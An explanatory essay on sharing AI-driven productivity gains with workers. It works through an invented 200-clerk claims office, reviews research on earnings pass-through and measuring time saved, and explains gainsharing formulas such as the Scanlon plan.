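# How firms can share AI productivity gains with the workers whose tasks are automated

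## Where the gain from automation goes when there is no plan

When a firm automates part of a job, the same staff can usually produce more or better work, or a smaller staff can produce the same amount. Economists call this a productivity gain. With AI, the gain to be shared is what remains after the firm has paid for the software and the people who run it. Sharing it means that some of it reaches the workers whose tasks were automated. Firms and unions have tried this for decades, using bonus formulas, company shares, shorter working weeks and funds for people who lost their jobs to machinery. The subject has come back because AI now does clerical, customer-service and programming work that earlier machines could not do, and because the law in most countries lets employers keep the whole saving.

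Owners can keep the gain from automation as profit, or customers can receive it through lower prices. Workers can receive it as wages, bonuses or shares, or as shorter hours for the same pay. Most cases are a mix, and the mix changes. If rivals buy the same software, prices tend to fall and the owners' part shrinks without anyone having planned it. The part that reaches workers, including any job protection, is called the pass-through.

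"Workers" covers two groups here, and their interests can clash. Some stay and do the remaining work alongside the software. Others are displaced, meaning they lose their jobs to automation. A raise for those who stay doesn't help those who were laid off, and a promise of no layoffs uses money that could have paid for the raise.

Firms have a fairly short list of ways to share the gain deliberately. Gainsharing pays workers a fixed share of the savings measured at their own plant, office or unit, so the firm and its workers must agree on how much AI saved, which is often disputed. Profit sharing pays them a share of the profit of the whole company or a division. Employee ownership gives them shares in their employer, directly or through a trust such as the American employee stock ownership plan (ESOP). An employer can also raise base pay without a formula, or shorten the working week without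 cutting pay. Displaced workers can receive severance, retraining or help from an automation fund, which employers set aside for people affected by new machinery or software.

### A claims office with 200 clerks

The example used here is an invented contractor that processes claims for insurers. It employs 200 clerks, each paid $60,000 a year for 1,800 hours of work, and handles 720,000 claims a year at $25 each. Revenue is $18 million. The clerks cost $12 million and everything else costs $4.2 million, which leaves the owners a profit of $1.8 million.

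The office then installs an AI system that costs $0.9 million a year and cuts the time per claim from 0.5 hours to 0.4. The same 720,000 claims now take 288,000 hours of work instead of 360,000. The 72,000 freed hours equal 40 full-time jobs and are worth $2.4 million in wages. After the cost of the system, the net gain is $1.5 million a year, or $37,500 for each job.

Freed hours are not yet money, though. Suppose all 200 clerks stay on full hours and full pay and the insurers send no more claims than before. The office then pays $0.9 million for software, saves nothing, and watches its profit fall by half. The $1.5 million appears only if the payroll shrinks or if the office fills the spare hours with work that somebody pays for. The simple case holds claims at 720,000, and under that assumption the whole net gain could go to any one of the four destinations:

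| Destination of the $1.5 million | Clerks who keep their jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 160 | Profit rises from $1.8 million to $3.3 million |
| Lower prices | 160 | The price of a claim falls from $25 to about $22.92 |
| Pay | 160 | Each remaining clerk earns $9,375 more, a rise of about 16% |
| Shorter hours at full pay | 185 | Each remaining clerk works about 243 fewer hours a year |

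Even the shorter-hours version loses 15 jobs, because the firm must cover the system's $0.9 million cost to keep profit unchanged.

With no plan, the employer keeps the gain at first (the top row). The 160 clerks who stay each handle 4,500 claims a year, up from 3,600, for the same salary. The 40 who leave lose a combined $2.4 million a year in wages until they find other work. The employer doesn't need to decide to withhold anything from the clerks, because it keeps the money unless it acts to share it. When the contract comes up for renewal and the insurers know that other contractors have the same software, some of the gain passes to them through a lower price (the second row), in a negotiation that doesn't include the clerks.

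### What workers have received so far

The most detailed evidence on AI and pay comes from Denmark, where researchers can match workers' reported chatbot use to official monthly earnings records. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard ran surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, each with about 25,000 workers in some 7,000 workplaces. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including clerical work, customer support, accounting and software development.

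Chatbot users earned about 7 percent more than similar non-users, but the same people already earned that premium before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method called difference-in-differences, leaves no difference. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings larger than 1 percent up to June 2024.

Part of the explanation is that the gains were small. Users reported saving 2.8 percent of their working hours on average, while controlled trials in some of the same occupations have often found productivity gains above 15 percent. Humlum and Vestergaard also asked users "Have AI chatbots affected your labor earnings?" and, if so, by how much, and compared the answers with the time each person reported saving. Only 3 to 7 percent of the time saving was passed on as higher earnings, and the 7 percent was at firms that encouraged people to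 use the tools.

That range has become the standard estimate of AI pass-through, but it is less certain than it looks. It is a ratio of two figures that workers reported themselves. The official earnings records are not precise enough to detect a rate that low, and the economists advise caution about the exact figure. It is safe to say that very little of the gain reaches workers' pay. At the claims office, where the time saving is 20 percent, a pass-through of 3 to 7 percent would give a clerk between $360 and $840 more a year.

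Workers keep only a small share of productivity gains from other sources too, and their share of the gains from chatbots is at the low end of the range. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Swedish research in which workers kept about 26 percent of changes in their own productivity and 10 percent of changes in their firm's, and a review that puts the firm-level figure at 5 to 15 percent.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) extended the earnings records to December 2024 and again found no effect on earnings or hours, ruling out effects larger than 2 percent. They found no extra earnings even among daily users, people who reported saving more than an hour a day, or people whose employers supplied the chatbot, trained them on it and encouraged its use. When asked, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

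Most of the saved time went into more work. Of the chatbot users, 85 percent reported moving the time they saved to other tasks, and in workplaces with active AI programmes about 17 percent had taken on entirely new ones, such as checking the software's output. As in the claims office example, these employers are still at the stage where freed hours have not become money, so there may not yet have been much profit to share.

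The exception was chatbot users who changed occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, as they moved into better-paid work where chatbots are more useful. They were too few to shift the average, and people who switch may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that workers' best chance of sharing in the gain was to take their skills to another occupation.

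The Danish results on displacement are reassuring but limited. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut total hours relative to others. The share of early-career staff in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between late 2022 and late 2024, but on the most pessimistic reading of the estimates, AI adoption accounts for about 0.14 points of that. However, the records stop in December 2024 and describe workers using chatbots as helpers, so they are weak evidence about offices where software takes over a fifth of the work.

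By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compared whole occupations by their exposure to language models and found that earnings rose in the highly exposed ones after ChatGPT's release, while unemployment did not change. Both findings could be true, because comparing users with non-users would miss a raise that everyone in an occupation got. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this in Denmark and found that their 11 occupations' share of all earnings and hours stayed at about 20 percent. Exposure is also a measure of what AI could do in a job, so a raise in an exposed occupation may not come from AI savings.

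In an experiment that ran from November 2024 to April 2025, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025, *Beliefs about Bots*) asked German tax advisers what they intended to do with the gain from automation. They analysed 1,736 responses, mostly from small practices, with a median of nine employees. Each respondent first guessed how much of the work in four tax occupations a computer could already do. A random three quarters of them then saw an official expert assessment for some or all of the occupations. The assessment was 100 percent for tax clerks and 62 percent for tax advisers. Almost everyone had guessed too low. Respondents who saw all four figures raised their estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points on average.

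With those new beliefs, they expected revenue to grow 1.6 percentage points more, profit 2.6 points more, and wages 0.3 points more. Their hiring and firing plans did not change. A government fee schedule fixes many of the prices these firms charge, so little of the gain can go to customers through lower prices, and the extra revenue has to come from clerks serving more clients. Tax clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023, which put them in an unusually strong position to get a raise. Brüll and colleagues conclude that the firms intend to keep the gains.

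I would trust the direction of that finding more than the contrast between 2.6 and 0.3, because the two are percentages of different sums.

At the claims office, the wage bill is nearly seven times the profit, so a 0.3 percent increase in wages ($36,000) is not far below a 2.6 percent increase in profit ($46,800). The split would be more lopsided in a tax practice whose partners take a larger share of the revenue. Both percentages are also only expectations, which don't commit an employer to anything.

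Some gains do reach workers on a large scale. *Who Profits from Patents?*, by Kline, Petkova and colleagues, links American patent applications from roughly 2001 to 2011 to the tax records of the firms and their staff. It compares firms whose first application was initially allowed with firms whose first was initially rejected. The two groups had looked alike beforehand, so the decision works rather like a lottery. Winning a valuable patent raised a firm's surplus, meaning wages plus operating profit, by about $12,400 per employee per year and earnings by about $3,700, so workers got roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar.

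Workers did not share the gain equally. People already employed when the firm applied for the patent captured about 61 cents of each dollar, or 48 cents excluding the inventors. Pay for new hires did not detectably change. The raises went mostly to men and to the better-paid half of the staff.

At thirty cents on the dollar, the workers' share at the claims office would be $450,000, or about $2,800 for each of the 160 clerks who stay. This benchmark is generous because a patent lets a firm charge more and gives it a reason to hire, and the firms in this study grew, while the claims office gains by needing fewer clerks.

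### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which keeping the gain from automation isn't good for firms, yet no firm shares its profit unless forced to.

The model has a few identical firms that sell to the public. Each starts with one worker on every task. AI can do a task for less than the wage, but each additional task is harder to hand over, so integration costs rise as a firm automates more. Each automated task results in one layoff. Each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate once, at the same time as its rivals.

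The workers are also the firms' customers. A laid-off worker recovers only part of the lost income through a new job or benefits, and would have spent some of the rest on the firms' products. In the basic version of the model, owners spend none of their profit on those products, so every layoff shrinks the market. Because the firms split the market equally, the firm that lays off the worker bears only its own share of the lost sales, and its rivals bear the rest.

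This example uses the paper's illustrative values and a wage of $60,000 in a sector with seven firms. AI costs 30 percent of the wage, so a layoff saves $42,000 before integration costs. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay and spends half of any income in the sector, so the layoff removes $21,000 of sales. One seventh of that, $3,000, falls on the firm that made the cut. Each firm therefore weighs the $42,000 saving against its own $3,000 loss, though the seven together ought to weigh it against the full $21,000.

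Let *s* be the saving per task, *ℓ* the sales lost per layoff, *N* the number of firms and *k* the steepness of the integration cost. A firm acting alone automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the fraction that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. If *k* equals the wage, the seven firms automate 65 percent of their tasks when 35 percent would have left them all richer. Workers lose too. Firms automate too much even if they foresee this, because a firm's own best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. A monopolist would automate the fraction that maximises profit, because it would bear all the lost sales itself. The gap between the two fractions widens as the number of firms grows.

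Suppose each firm decides for itself whether to share some of its profit with its workers. Each dollar shared costs the owners a dollar, but the firm gets back only about 7 cents, because the workers spend half of the dollar in the sector and the firm receives one seventh of that spending. Each firm therefore does best by sharing nothing, whatever the other firms do.

A law could make all the firms share their profits. In this example, requiring them to share 20 percent would lower automation from 65 percent to about 64.5 percent, and requiring them to share all of it would lower automation to about 61 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss a layoff imposes on rivals ($18,000 here), would bring automation down to 35 percent. In this argument, profit sharing does little to slow automation, but it still moves money to workers,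 which is probably what a union negotiator wants.

The result about voluntary sharing follows almost directly from the model's narrow assumption about what sharing can do. In the model, a profit share benefits the firm only because its workers buy more of its product. It doesn't make them work harder, stay longer or explain to the engineers how the job is really done. Under this assumption, the result is even stronger for the claims office than for the seven firms, because clerks don't buy claims processing and the 7 cents would be zero.

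The over-automation result rests on other assumptions. The model has identical firms, one sector, one period and fixed wages, though over-automation persists in a version where wages fall as unemployment rises. The most important assumption is that laid-off workers do not recover their old income. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses, but they say their paper describes a structural vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

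In another model from the same year, automation can raise or lower long-run consumption. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, simulated an economy where households save, gain or lose skills, and own a share of the profits from automation. Long-run consumption falls if automation hits low-skilled workers hard, retraining goes badly, old equipment loses its value fast and few people own the gains. It rises with stronger productivity, less exposure to automation and broader ownership. A rough reading of American data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two cases. The pessimistic version is a stress test with chosen parameters, so neither model is a forecast. Ownership matters much more in Bayraktar's model, because it determines whether a household that loses wages gets anything back.

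### Why a firm might share anyway

The no-sharing result becomes a usable test if we drop the assumption behind it. Giving away the first 1 percent of profit pays for itself if it raises profit by more than 1 percent. Workers' spending will never raise profit that much, but other effects of sharing might. Workers can also sometimes insist on a share even when sharing doesn't pay for itself.

The oldest way for workers to get a share of the gain is to demand it, as unions in South Korea have done in disputes over company bonuses. At the claims office, a week's strike would hold up about $346,000 of billings and save the owners about $231,000 in wages, costing them roughly $115,000. A strike would have to last 13 weeks to cancel out one year's net gain from automation. The clerks' main threat is that the insurers might take their claims elsewhere during the strike. That threat is stronger before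 the system works than after, when the office has 40 fewer people to bargain with and the software would keep running through a strike.

The Danish evidence gives limited support for bargaining. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on the earnings of teachers, whose pay is set in central agreements, or of software developers and marketing staff, who negotiate for themselves. In their earlier paper, they suggest that one reason is that many people took up chatbots on their own initiative. Workers whose employers never endorsed the tool are poorly placed to use it to ask for a raise, since they would have to reveal how much less time their job now takes.

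Keeping staff is the motive with the best evidence. Kline and colleagues explain their patent results by arguing that experienced workers are expensive to replace, so a firm that is doing well pays them extra to stay. Retention rose after a patent, most of all in the groups that got the biggest raises. They estimate that replacing an experienced worker at these firms costs about as much as a new hire earns in a year, and that the workers receive around 73 percent of that cost as extra pay.

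If replacing a clerk cost a full $60,000, a $450,000 share would pay for itself by preventing eight resignations a year. If it cost $15,000, which seems more likely for routine claims work, the share would have to prevent 30 a year in a staff of 160. While the office has 40 more clerks than it needs, each resignation also saves it a severance payment. Retention is therefore a reason to share with the workers who are hardest to replace, and they are seldom those whose tasks have just been automated. The German tax firms fit this pattern, since they expected to give their clerks almost nothing extra even while clerks were scarce.

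The gain also depends on what the workers know. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that a firm collects the saving on every task it automates, once it has paid to integrate the software. In practice, a clerk usually has to work out which claims the system gets wrong, which steps it can skip and what to do with the time saved. In the Danish surveys, workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported benefits 10 to 40 percent larger than those whose employers did not, and they were better able to use the time saved to take on more work. This shows that the size of the gain depends on how the employer introduces the software, though it doesn't prove that a bonus would have the same effect as encouragement.

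Suppose the clerks at the claims office accept the new system but don't help fix it, and the time per claim falls only to 0.45 hours. That frees 36,000 hours, worth $1.2 million, so the net gain is $0.3 million after the $0.9 million cost of the system. With the clerks' help, the net gain is $1.5 million. Owners who gave up $450,000 to get that help would keep $1.05 million, more than three times what they would have had by sharing nothing. On these numbers, a self-interested employer would share, so the no-sharing result doesn't hold.

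Getting from 0.45 hours to 0.4, however, raises the number of surplus jobs from 20 to 40. A clerk who expects to lose one of those extra 20 jobs has no reason to help, because only the people who stay will collect the bonus.

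## Measuring what AI has saved

The claims office figures assume that everyone knows the time per claim fell from 0.5 hours to 0.4. In a real office, someone has to measure this, and the firm and its workers will want different answers because the result determines how much money there is to share. They have to agree on what counts as output, which past period to compare with, whether the work itself has changed, what the AI really costs, and when a saved hour counts as a saving.

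### From claims handled to hours saved

A claims office can easily measure its output in claims, since the insurers pay $25 for each one. But if it counts every claim a clerk closes, a claim closed wrongly and reopened a week later counts twice. Counting only claims that are still closed after 90 days is better, though it delays the figures by three months.

Many jobs have no standard unit of output. Shore (2026), a software consultant, points out in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that features and bug fixes vary in size, so counting them doesn't show which software team is faster. He defines productivity as the value produced divided by the money spent. That definition is sound but hard to use in a bonus formula, because nobody knows what a new feature is worth in the month it ships. For this kind of work, a firm will probably find it easier to share profit than measured savings.

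The baseline, the past performance against which the office measures the gain, is easier to manipulate. Suppose the clerks propose a quarter in which many of them were new and a claim took 0.55 hours. The measured saving would then be 108,000 hours a year and the net gain $2.7 million. Management might prefer the best quarter on record, when a claim took 0.46 hours. That would reduce the saving to 43,200 hours and the net gain to $0.54 million, with the same software and the same clerks. An average over the two years before the software arrived is harder to rig and evens out seasonal variation.

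Even an honest baseline can mislead if the staff have changed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) uses records for 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company, which gave its agents an AI assistant at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. In the simplest comparison, which adjusted only for month and location, agents with the assistant resolved 23.9 percent more customer problems per hour. The figure fell to 15.2 percent after adjusting for differences between individual agents and for months of experience as well, so more than a third of the first estimate had nothing to do with AI. The agents who got the assistant had already been faster, resolving 2.0 problems an hour against 1.7 for those who never got it.

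The mix of work can change too. Suppose three quarters of the claims are simple and take 0.4 hours each, and the rest take 0.8, for an average of 0.5. If the insurers start sending 80 percent simple claims, the average drops to 0.48 without anyone working faster. Over a year that is 14,400 hours, worth $480,000, which the office would wrongly credit to the AI if it compared only the averages. It can avoid this by recording the old time for each type of claim and working out how many hours this year's claims would have taken at those times.

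That correction works because the insurers decide which claims arrive. It overstates the gain where workers choose their own tasks, as METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, explains in a note on how people switch tasks. In its example, a programmer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the programmer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work would now take six hours, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value lies between the two, because the extra pull requests were not worth doing when each took an hour. If AI makes pull requests five times faster, the range widens to between 67 and 200 percent.

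Firms need to measure quality separately, because speed and customer ratings can both improve while the underlying problem goes unsolved. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that gave randomly chosen after-sales agents an AI assistant. Those agents finished chats faster and got better ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the best-rated fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers came back.

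At the claims office, the equivalent of a returning customer is a reopened claim. If the share of claims that clerks have to reopen rises from 3 to 6 percent and each reopened claim takes another half hour, the office loses 10,800 hours, or 15 percent of the apparent saving. The office will miss this loss if it relies on the software's log of handling times, but it can detect it by dividing all paid hours by the number of claims finally settled.

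The office must then subtract the cost of the AI. The $0.9 million might consist of $360,000 for licences, $270,000 in usage fees, $90,000 for training, and $180,000 for three people who check the system's output. Checking is the easiest cost to miss because it often falls on someone other than the person who got faster. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes software records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, where individual developers kept their gains, but the time colleagues spent reviewing their work and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster than those gains. If the claims office left out its three checkers, its net gain would appear to be $1.68 million. If it listed them as an AI cost and also counted their hours in the time per claim, it would subtract their cost twice. The parties should also agree on how many years to spread the set-up costs over, since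 management could erase the first year's gain by charging them all to that year.

### When saved time becomes money

The table shows what the 72,000 hours are worth if the office takes them off the payroll, sells them, uses them to do work it now outsources, or leaves them idle. The extra-claims row assumes that every cost except the clerks' wages rises in proportion to the number of claims.

| What happens to the 72,000 hours | Money saved or earned | Cost of AI | Net result |
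|---|---|---|---|
| All leave the payroll (40 jobs) | $2.4 million | $0.9 million | gain of $1.5 million |
| Half leave the payroll (20 jobs) | $1.2 million | $0.9 million | gain of $0.3 million |
| Clerks handle 180,000 extra claims | $3.45 million | $1.125 million | gain of $2.325 million |
| Clerks use 18,000 hours to replace a $600,000 agency contract | $0.6 million | $0.9 million | loss of $0.3 million |
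| Nobody leaves and volume is unchanged | nothing | $0.9 million | loss of $0.9 million |

The firm gains more by using the saved hours to process extra claims than by cutting them, because each claim brings in more than the wages spent processing it. About 50,000 extra claims, 7 percent more than now, would cover the cost of the AI. About 134,000, or 19 percent more, would match the $1.5 million from cutting 40 jobs while keeping all 200 clerks. But the insurers may not have that many more claims to send.

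The gain also depends on how quickly the payroll shrinks. Suppose the office lays nobody off but doesn't replace the 30 clerks who leave voluntarily each year. If they leave at an even rate, an average of 15 jobs are vacant during the first year, which saves $0.9 million, the same as the cost of the AI. The gain for that year is zero, even though every claim takes 20 percent less time from the first day.

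A plan that pays workers a share of AI savings can measure those savings in hours freed or in cash. If it counts hours, the owners carry the risk that the hours sit idle, and in a bad year they owe a bonus on money they never received. If it counts cash, the clerks carry that risk, although finding new work for them is management's job. A cash rule also gives the workers who stay a reason to welcome layoffs, since cutting the payroll is usually the quickest way to produce cash. A sensible compromise is to count cash but include the income from extra claims, so that growth as well as layoffs can add to the bonus pool.

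### Felt gains and measured gains

Asking workers how much time they save would be much cheaper, but their answers can be far wrong, and the best evidence of this comes from programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each taking about two hours, before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the tasks were listed first, nobody had to count lines of code or pull requests, which AI can inflate without any more work getting done.

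Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they thought the saving had been 20 percent. The tasks with AI took 19 percent longer. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to what current tools do. What matters for a sharing plan is the gap between the developers' impressions and their recorded times. It was about 40 percentage points, twice the time saving at the claims office.

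METR's second trial (2026) covered 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to cut the time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new ones, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial's design had broken down. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Some worked on other things while the AI ran and found it hard to report how long a task had taken. An employer who waits until everyone depends on AI to measure the time saved will have the same trouble.

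By November 2026, METR was comparing one generation of AI with the next. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, randomly assigned. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. An office could test a software upgrade the same way, even once nobody remembers working without AI, though adjusting a bonus formula for new equipment raises its own problems.

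Surveys still produce much higher estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR (2026) also had an AI model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, and the researcher treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain. A vendor's dashboard that reports "hours saved" may well rest on a similar guess, which would make it a poor basis for bonuses.

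Customer support gives cleaner evidence than programming because the company's systems record each agent's chats and how many problems they resolve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an average gain of 15 percent, but it varied widely with skill and experience. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 percent more problems per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

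The tool's developer trained it on the company's past conversations and gave extra weight to those of top-performing agents, so it passed on the methods of the people who gained least from it. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely kept some of what they learned, and during software outages they still worked faster than they had before the tool arrived.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay and had probably risen with the AI assistant. The managers also warned that companies commonly raise bonus targets when too many agents hit them, which can turn into deliberately resetting the baseline.

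### What companies report

Executives, like workers, may overestimate the gain from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gave an average productivity gain of 0.6 percent for 2025 and an expected 1.8 percent for 2026. The executives' direct estimates were consistently higher.

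Baslandze and colleagues think the difference mostly reflects a delay before better work brings in revenue. The claims office shows how the difference can arise without anyone exaggerating. A manager there would be right to say that the clerks handle 25 percent more claims per hour. But if all 200 stay and the insurers send no more claims, revenue per clerk is still $90,000. It rises to $112,500 only if 40 of them leave. Both survey measures depend on an executive's opinion of what AI caused, not on audited accounts.

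For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Roughly 70 percent of the firms had adopted AI, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, NBER's summary of the survey. Nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, partly by cutting employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected employment to grow by 0.5 percent.

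These answers are about a year old and mostly describe firms that had bought a few subscriptions. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median large firm expected to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median small firm $357. The claims office spends $4,500 per clerk. A near-zero average is weak evidence about an office that has handed a fifth of its clerical work to software, so that office needs to measure its own result.

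### Did the tool, the workers or the market produce the gain?

Suppose the claims office has done all this properly and both sides accept the $1.5 million. They can still disagree about who earned it.

Management argues that the firm bought the system, paid for the training, reorganised the work and took the risk. If the clerks had ended up no faster, the owners would have lost $0.9 million a year and the clerks would have lost nothing. Pant (2026), in *Who keeps the AI dividend?*, grants that this argument has force but thinks it proves too much, because employers paid for spreadsheets too, and nobody concludes that a financial analyst who is good with Excel deserves no credit for the result.

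Pant, a technology executive, argues that the worker's skill makes access to a tool valuable, and cites an experiment with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it produced work of 40 percent higher quality. On similar-looking tasks that did not suit it, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants working without it. At the claims office, the clerk has to tell these two kinds of task apart.

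The customer-support evidence fits this argument badly, because there the assistant helped the least skilled agents most. It gives workers a different claim to the gains, which is that the tool learned the job from them. But that claim belongs mainly to the top performers, some of whom may have left the company. If the claims office paid each clerk for their own increase in speed, it would reward the novices and pay almost nothing to the experts whose old files had trained the system. That is a good reason to measure the gain for the whole office.

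Some of the gain may come from price changes rather than from either side. If the insurers agree to pay $26 a claim at the next renewal, the office takes in $720,000 more without anyone working differently. If rivals with the same software force the price down to $22.92, the owners' gain disappears even though the clerks work just as fast. The parties can exclude price changes from the measurement by valuing the saved hours at a wage they fix in advance.

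Even outsiders with unusual access find it hard to separate causes. METR spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic in 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the investigators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. However, the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how they analysed the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A union's expert would face a similar problem at the claims office, because the employer holds the logs.

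A good experiment can separate the effect of introducing AI from the effect of the market, but it can't divide that effect between the tool and the workers, because the gain depends on both. In the previous section, the system produced a net gain of $0.3 million without the clerks' help and $1.5 million with it. Removing their help would therefore lose $1.2 million, while removing the system would lose the whole $1.5 million. These contributions add up to $2.7 million, which is more than the $1.5 million there is to share, so the firm and the clerks can each truthfully say that most of the gain depended on their contribution.

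Game theorists have a standard way to divide such a sum, the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which they could have joined. If the system comes first, it adds $0.3 million and the clerks' help adds $1.2 million. If the clerks' help comes first, it adds nothing until the system arrives and adds all $1.5 million. The average is $0.9 million for the system and $0.6 million for the clerks. A negotiator could defend 40 percent for the clerks as an opening figure, but the owners don't have to accept it, and more careful measurement won't settle how to divide the money.

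### Pilots, staggered rollout and an agreed baseline

To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the claims office can give the system to half of its clerks first. Suppose it has 20 teams of ten and draws lots, so that ten teams start in January and the other ten wait until July. Both groups start at 0.5 hours per claim. Over the spring, the insurers send simpler claims. By June, the teams with the system take 0.38 hours per claim and the waiting teams take 0.48. A before-and-after comparison would put the AI's saving at 0.12 hours per claim, or $2.88 million a year. The comparison between teams puts it at 0.10 hours, or $2.4 million.

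Drawing lots matters because managers otherwise tend to choose who gets the AI, and at the software company the agents who got the assistant were already faster. Staggering the rollout is little trouble if the firm can't train everyone at once anyway, which is why that company spread its rollout over several months. Six months should be long enough to measure the gain in similar work, since the gain there appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then held steady.

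In a pilot, teams still waiting for the system can pick up tricks from colleagues who have it, which makes the gain look smaller than it is. Clerks who think the result will decide how many of them lose their jobs have a reason to work slowly with the new system, so the office needs to make a promise about jobs before the pilot if it wants accurate numbers. Small pilots are also imprecise. METR's first trial, with 16 developers, could only place the slowdown between 2 and 39 percent. The parties should decide beforehand how to handle such a range, for instance by paying on the lower end at first and topping up later if the gain holds.

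In July the waiting teams get the system and the comparison ends. From then on, the office needs an agreed figure, such as 0.10 hours saved per claim for the next three years, and a written baseline. The baseline should define a settled claim and list the old time for each type of claim, the wage used to value an hour and the AI costs that management may deduct. It should also specify who can inspect the logs and when either side can ask to renegotiate. The clerks' representatives and management have to write it before the office installs the system, because within a year or so there may be nobody still processing claims the old way for them to time.

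## Paying a share of measured savings: gainsharing

Once the claims office and its clerks agree on a baseline, they can work out how many hours the AI system saves, but they still need a formula that turns those hours into pay. Gainsharing plans usually pay the workers' share as a weekly or monthly bonus. American manufacturers have used them since the 1930s, mostly in three versions called Scanlon, Rucker and Improshare. Each compares the labour a firm uses now with the labour it would have used for the same output in a base period. The Scanlon and Rucker plans count that labour in dollars, while Improshare counts it in hours. When a firm replaces payroll with software, the choice of formula can decide whether the owners gain or lose by buying the software.

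In the simple case, 160 clerks stay and handle the same claims at the same price. Payroll falls from $12 million to $9.6 million, and the AI system costs $0.9 million a year.

### The Scanlon plan

Joseph Scanlon was a steelworker and the president of his union local. According to Siegel and Weinberg's *Labor-Management Cooperation* (1982), he tried out his plan in the late 1930s at a small company that was struggling to pay union wages. Committees of workers and managers reviewed suggestions for improving the work, and if labour costs then fell relative to sales, everyone got a bonus, including supervisors and office staff. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971), Scanlon rejected individual bonuses because he thought they made workers secretive and set them against each other.

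The formula has two steps:

- base ratio = payroll ÷ sales value of production, both from the base period
- bonus pool = (base ratio × current sales value) − current payroll

Sales value means sales adjusted for changes in stock. A claims office holds no stock, so its sales value equals its revenue. Before AI, the office had a payroll of $12 million and revenue of $18 million, a ratio of two thirds. Revenue hasn't changed, so the formula still allows a payroll of $12 million. The actual payroll is $9.6 million, which leaves a pool of $2.4 million. Most Scanlon plans first set some of the pool aside for months when labour costs exceed the allowance, then give workers 75 percent of the rest and the company 25 percent. Over a full year with no such months, the clerks would get $1.8 million, or $11,250 each.

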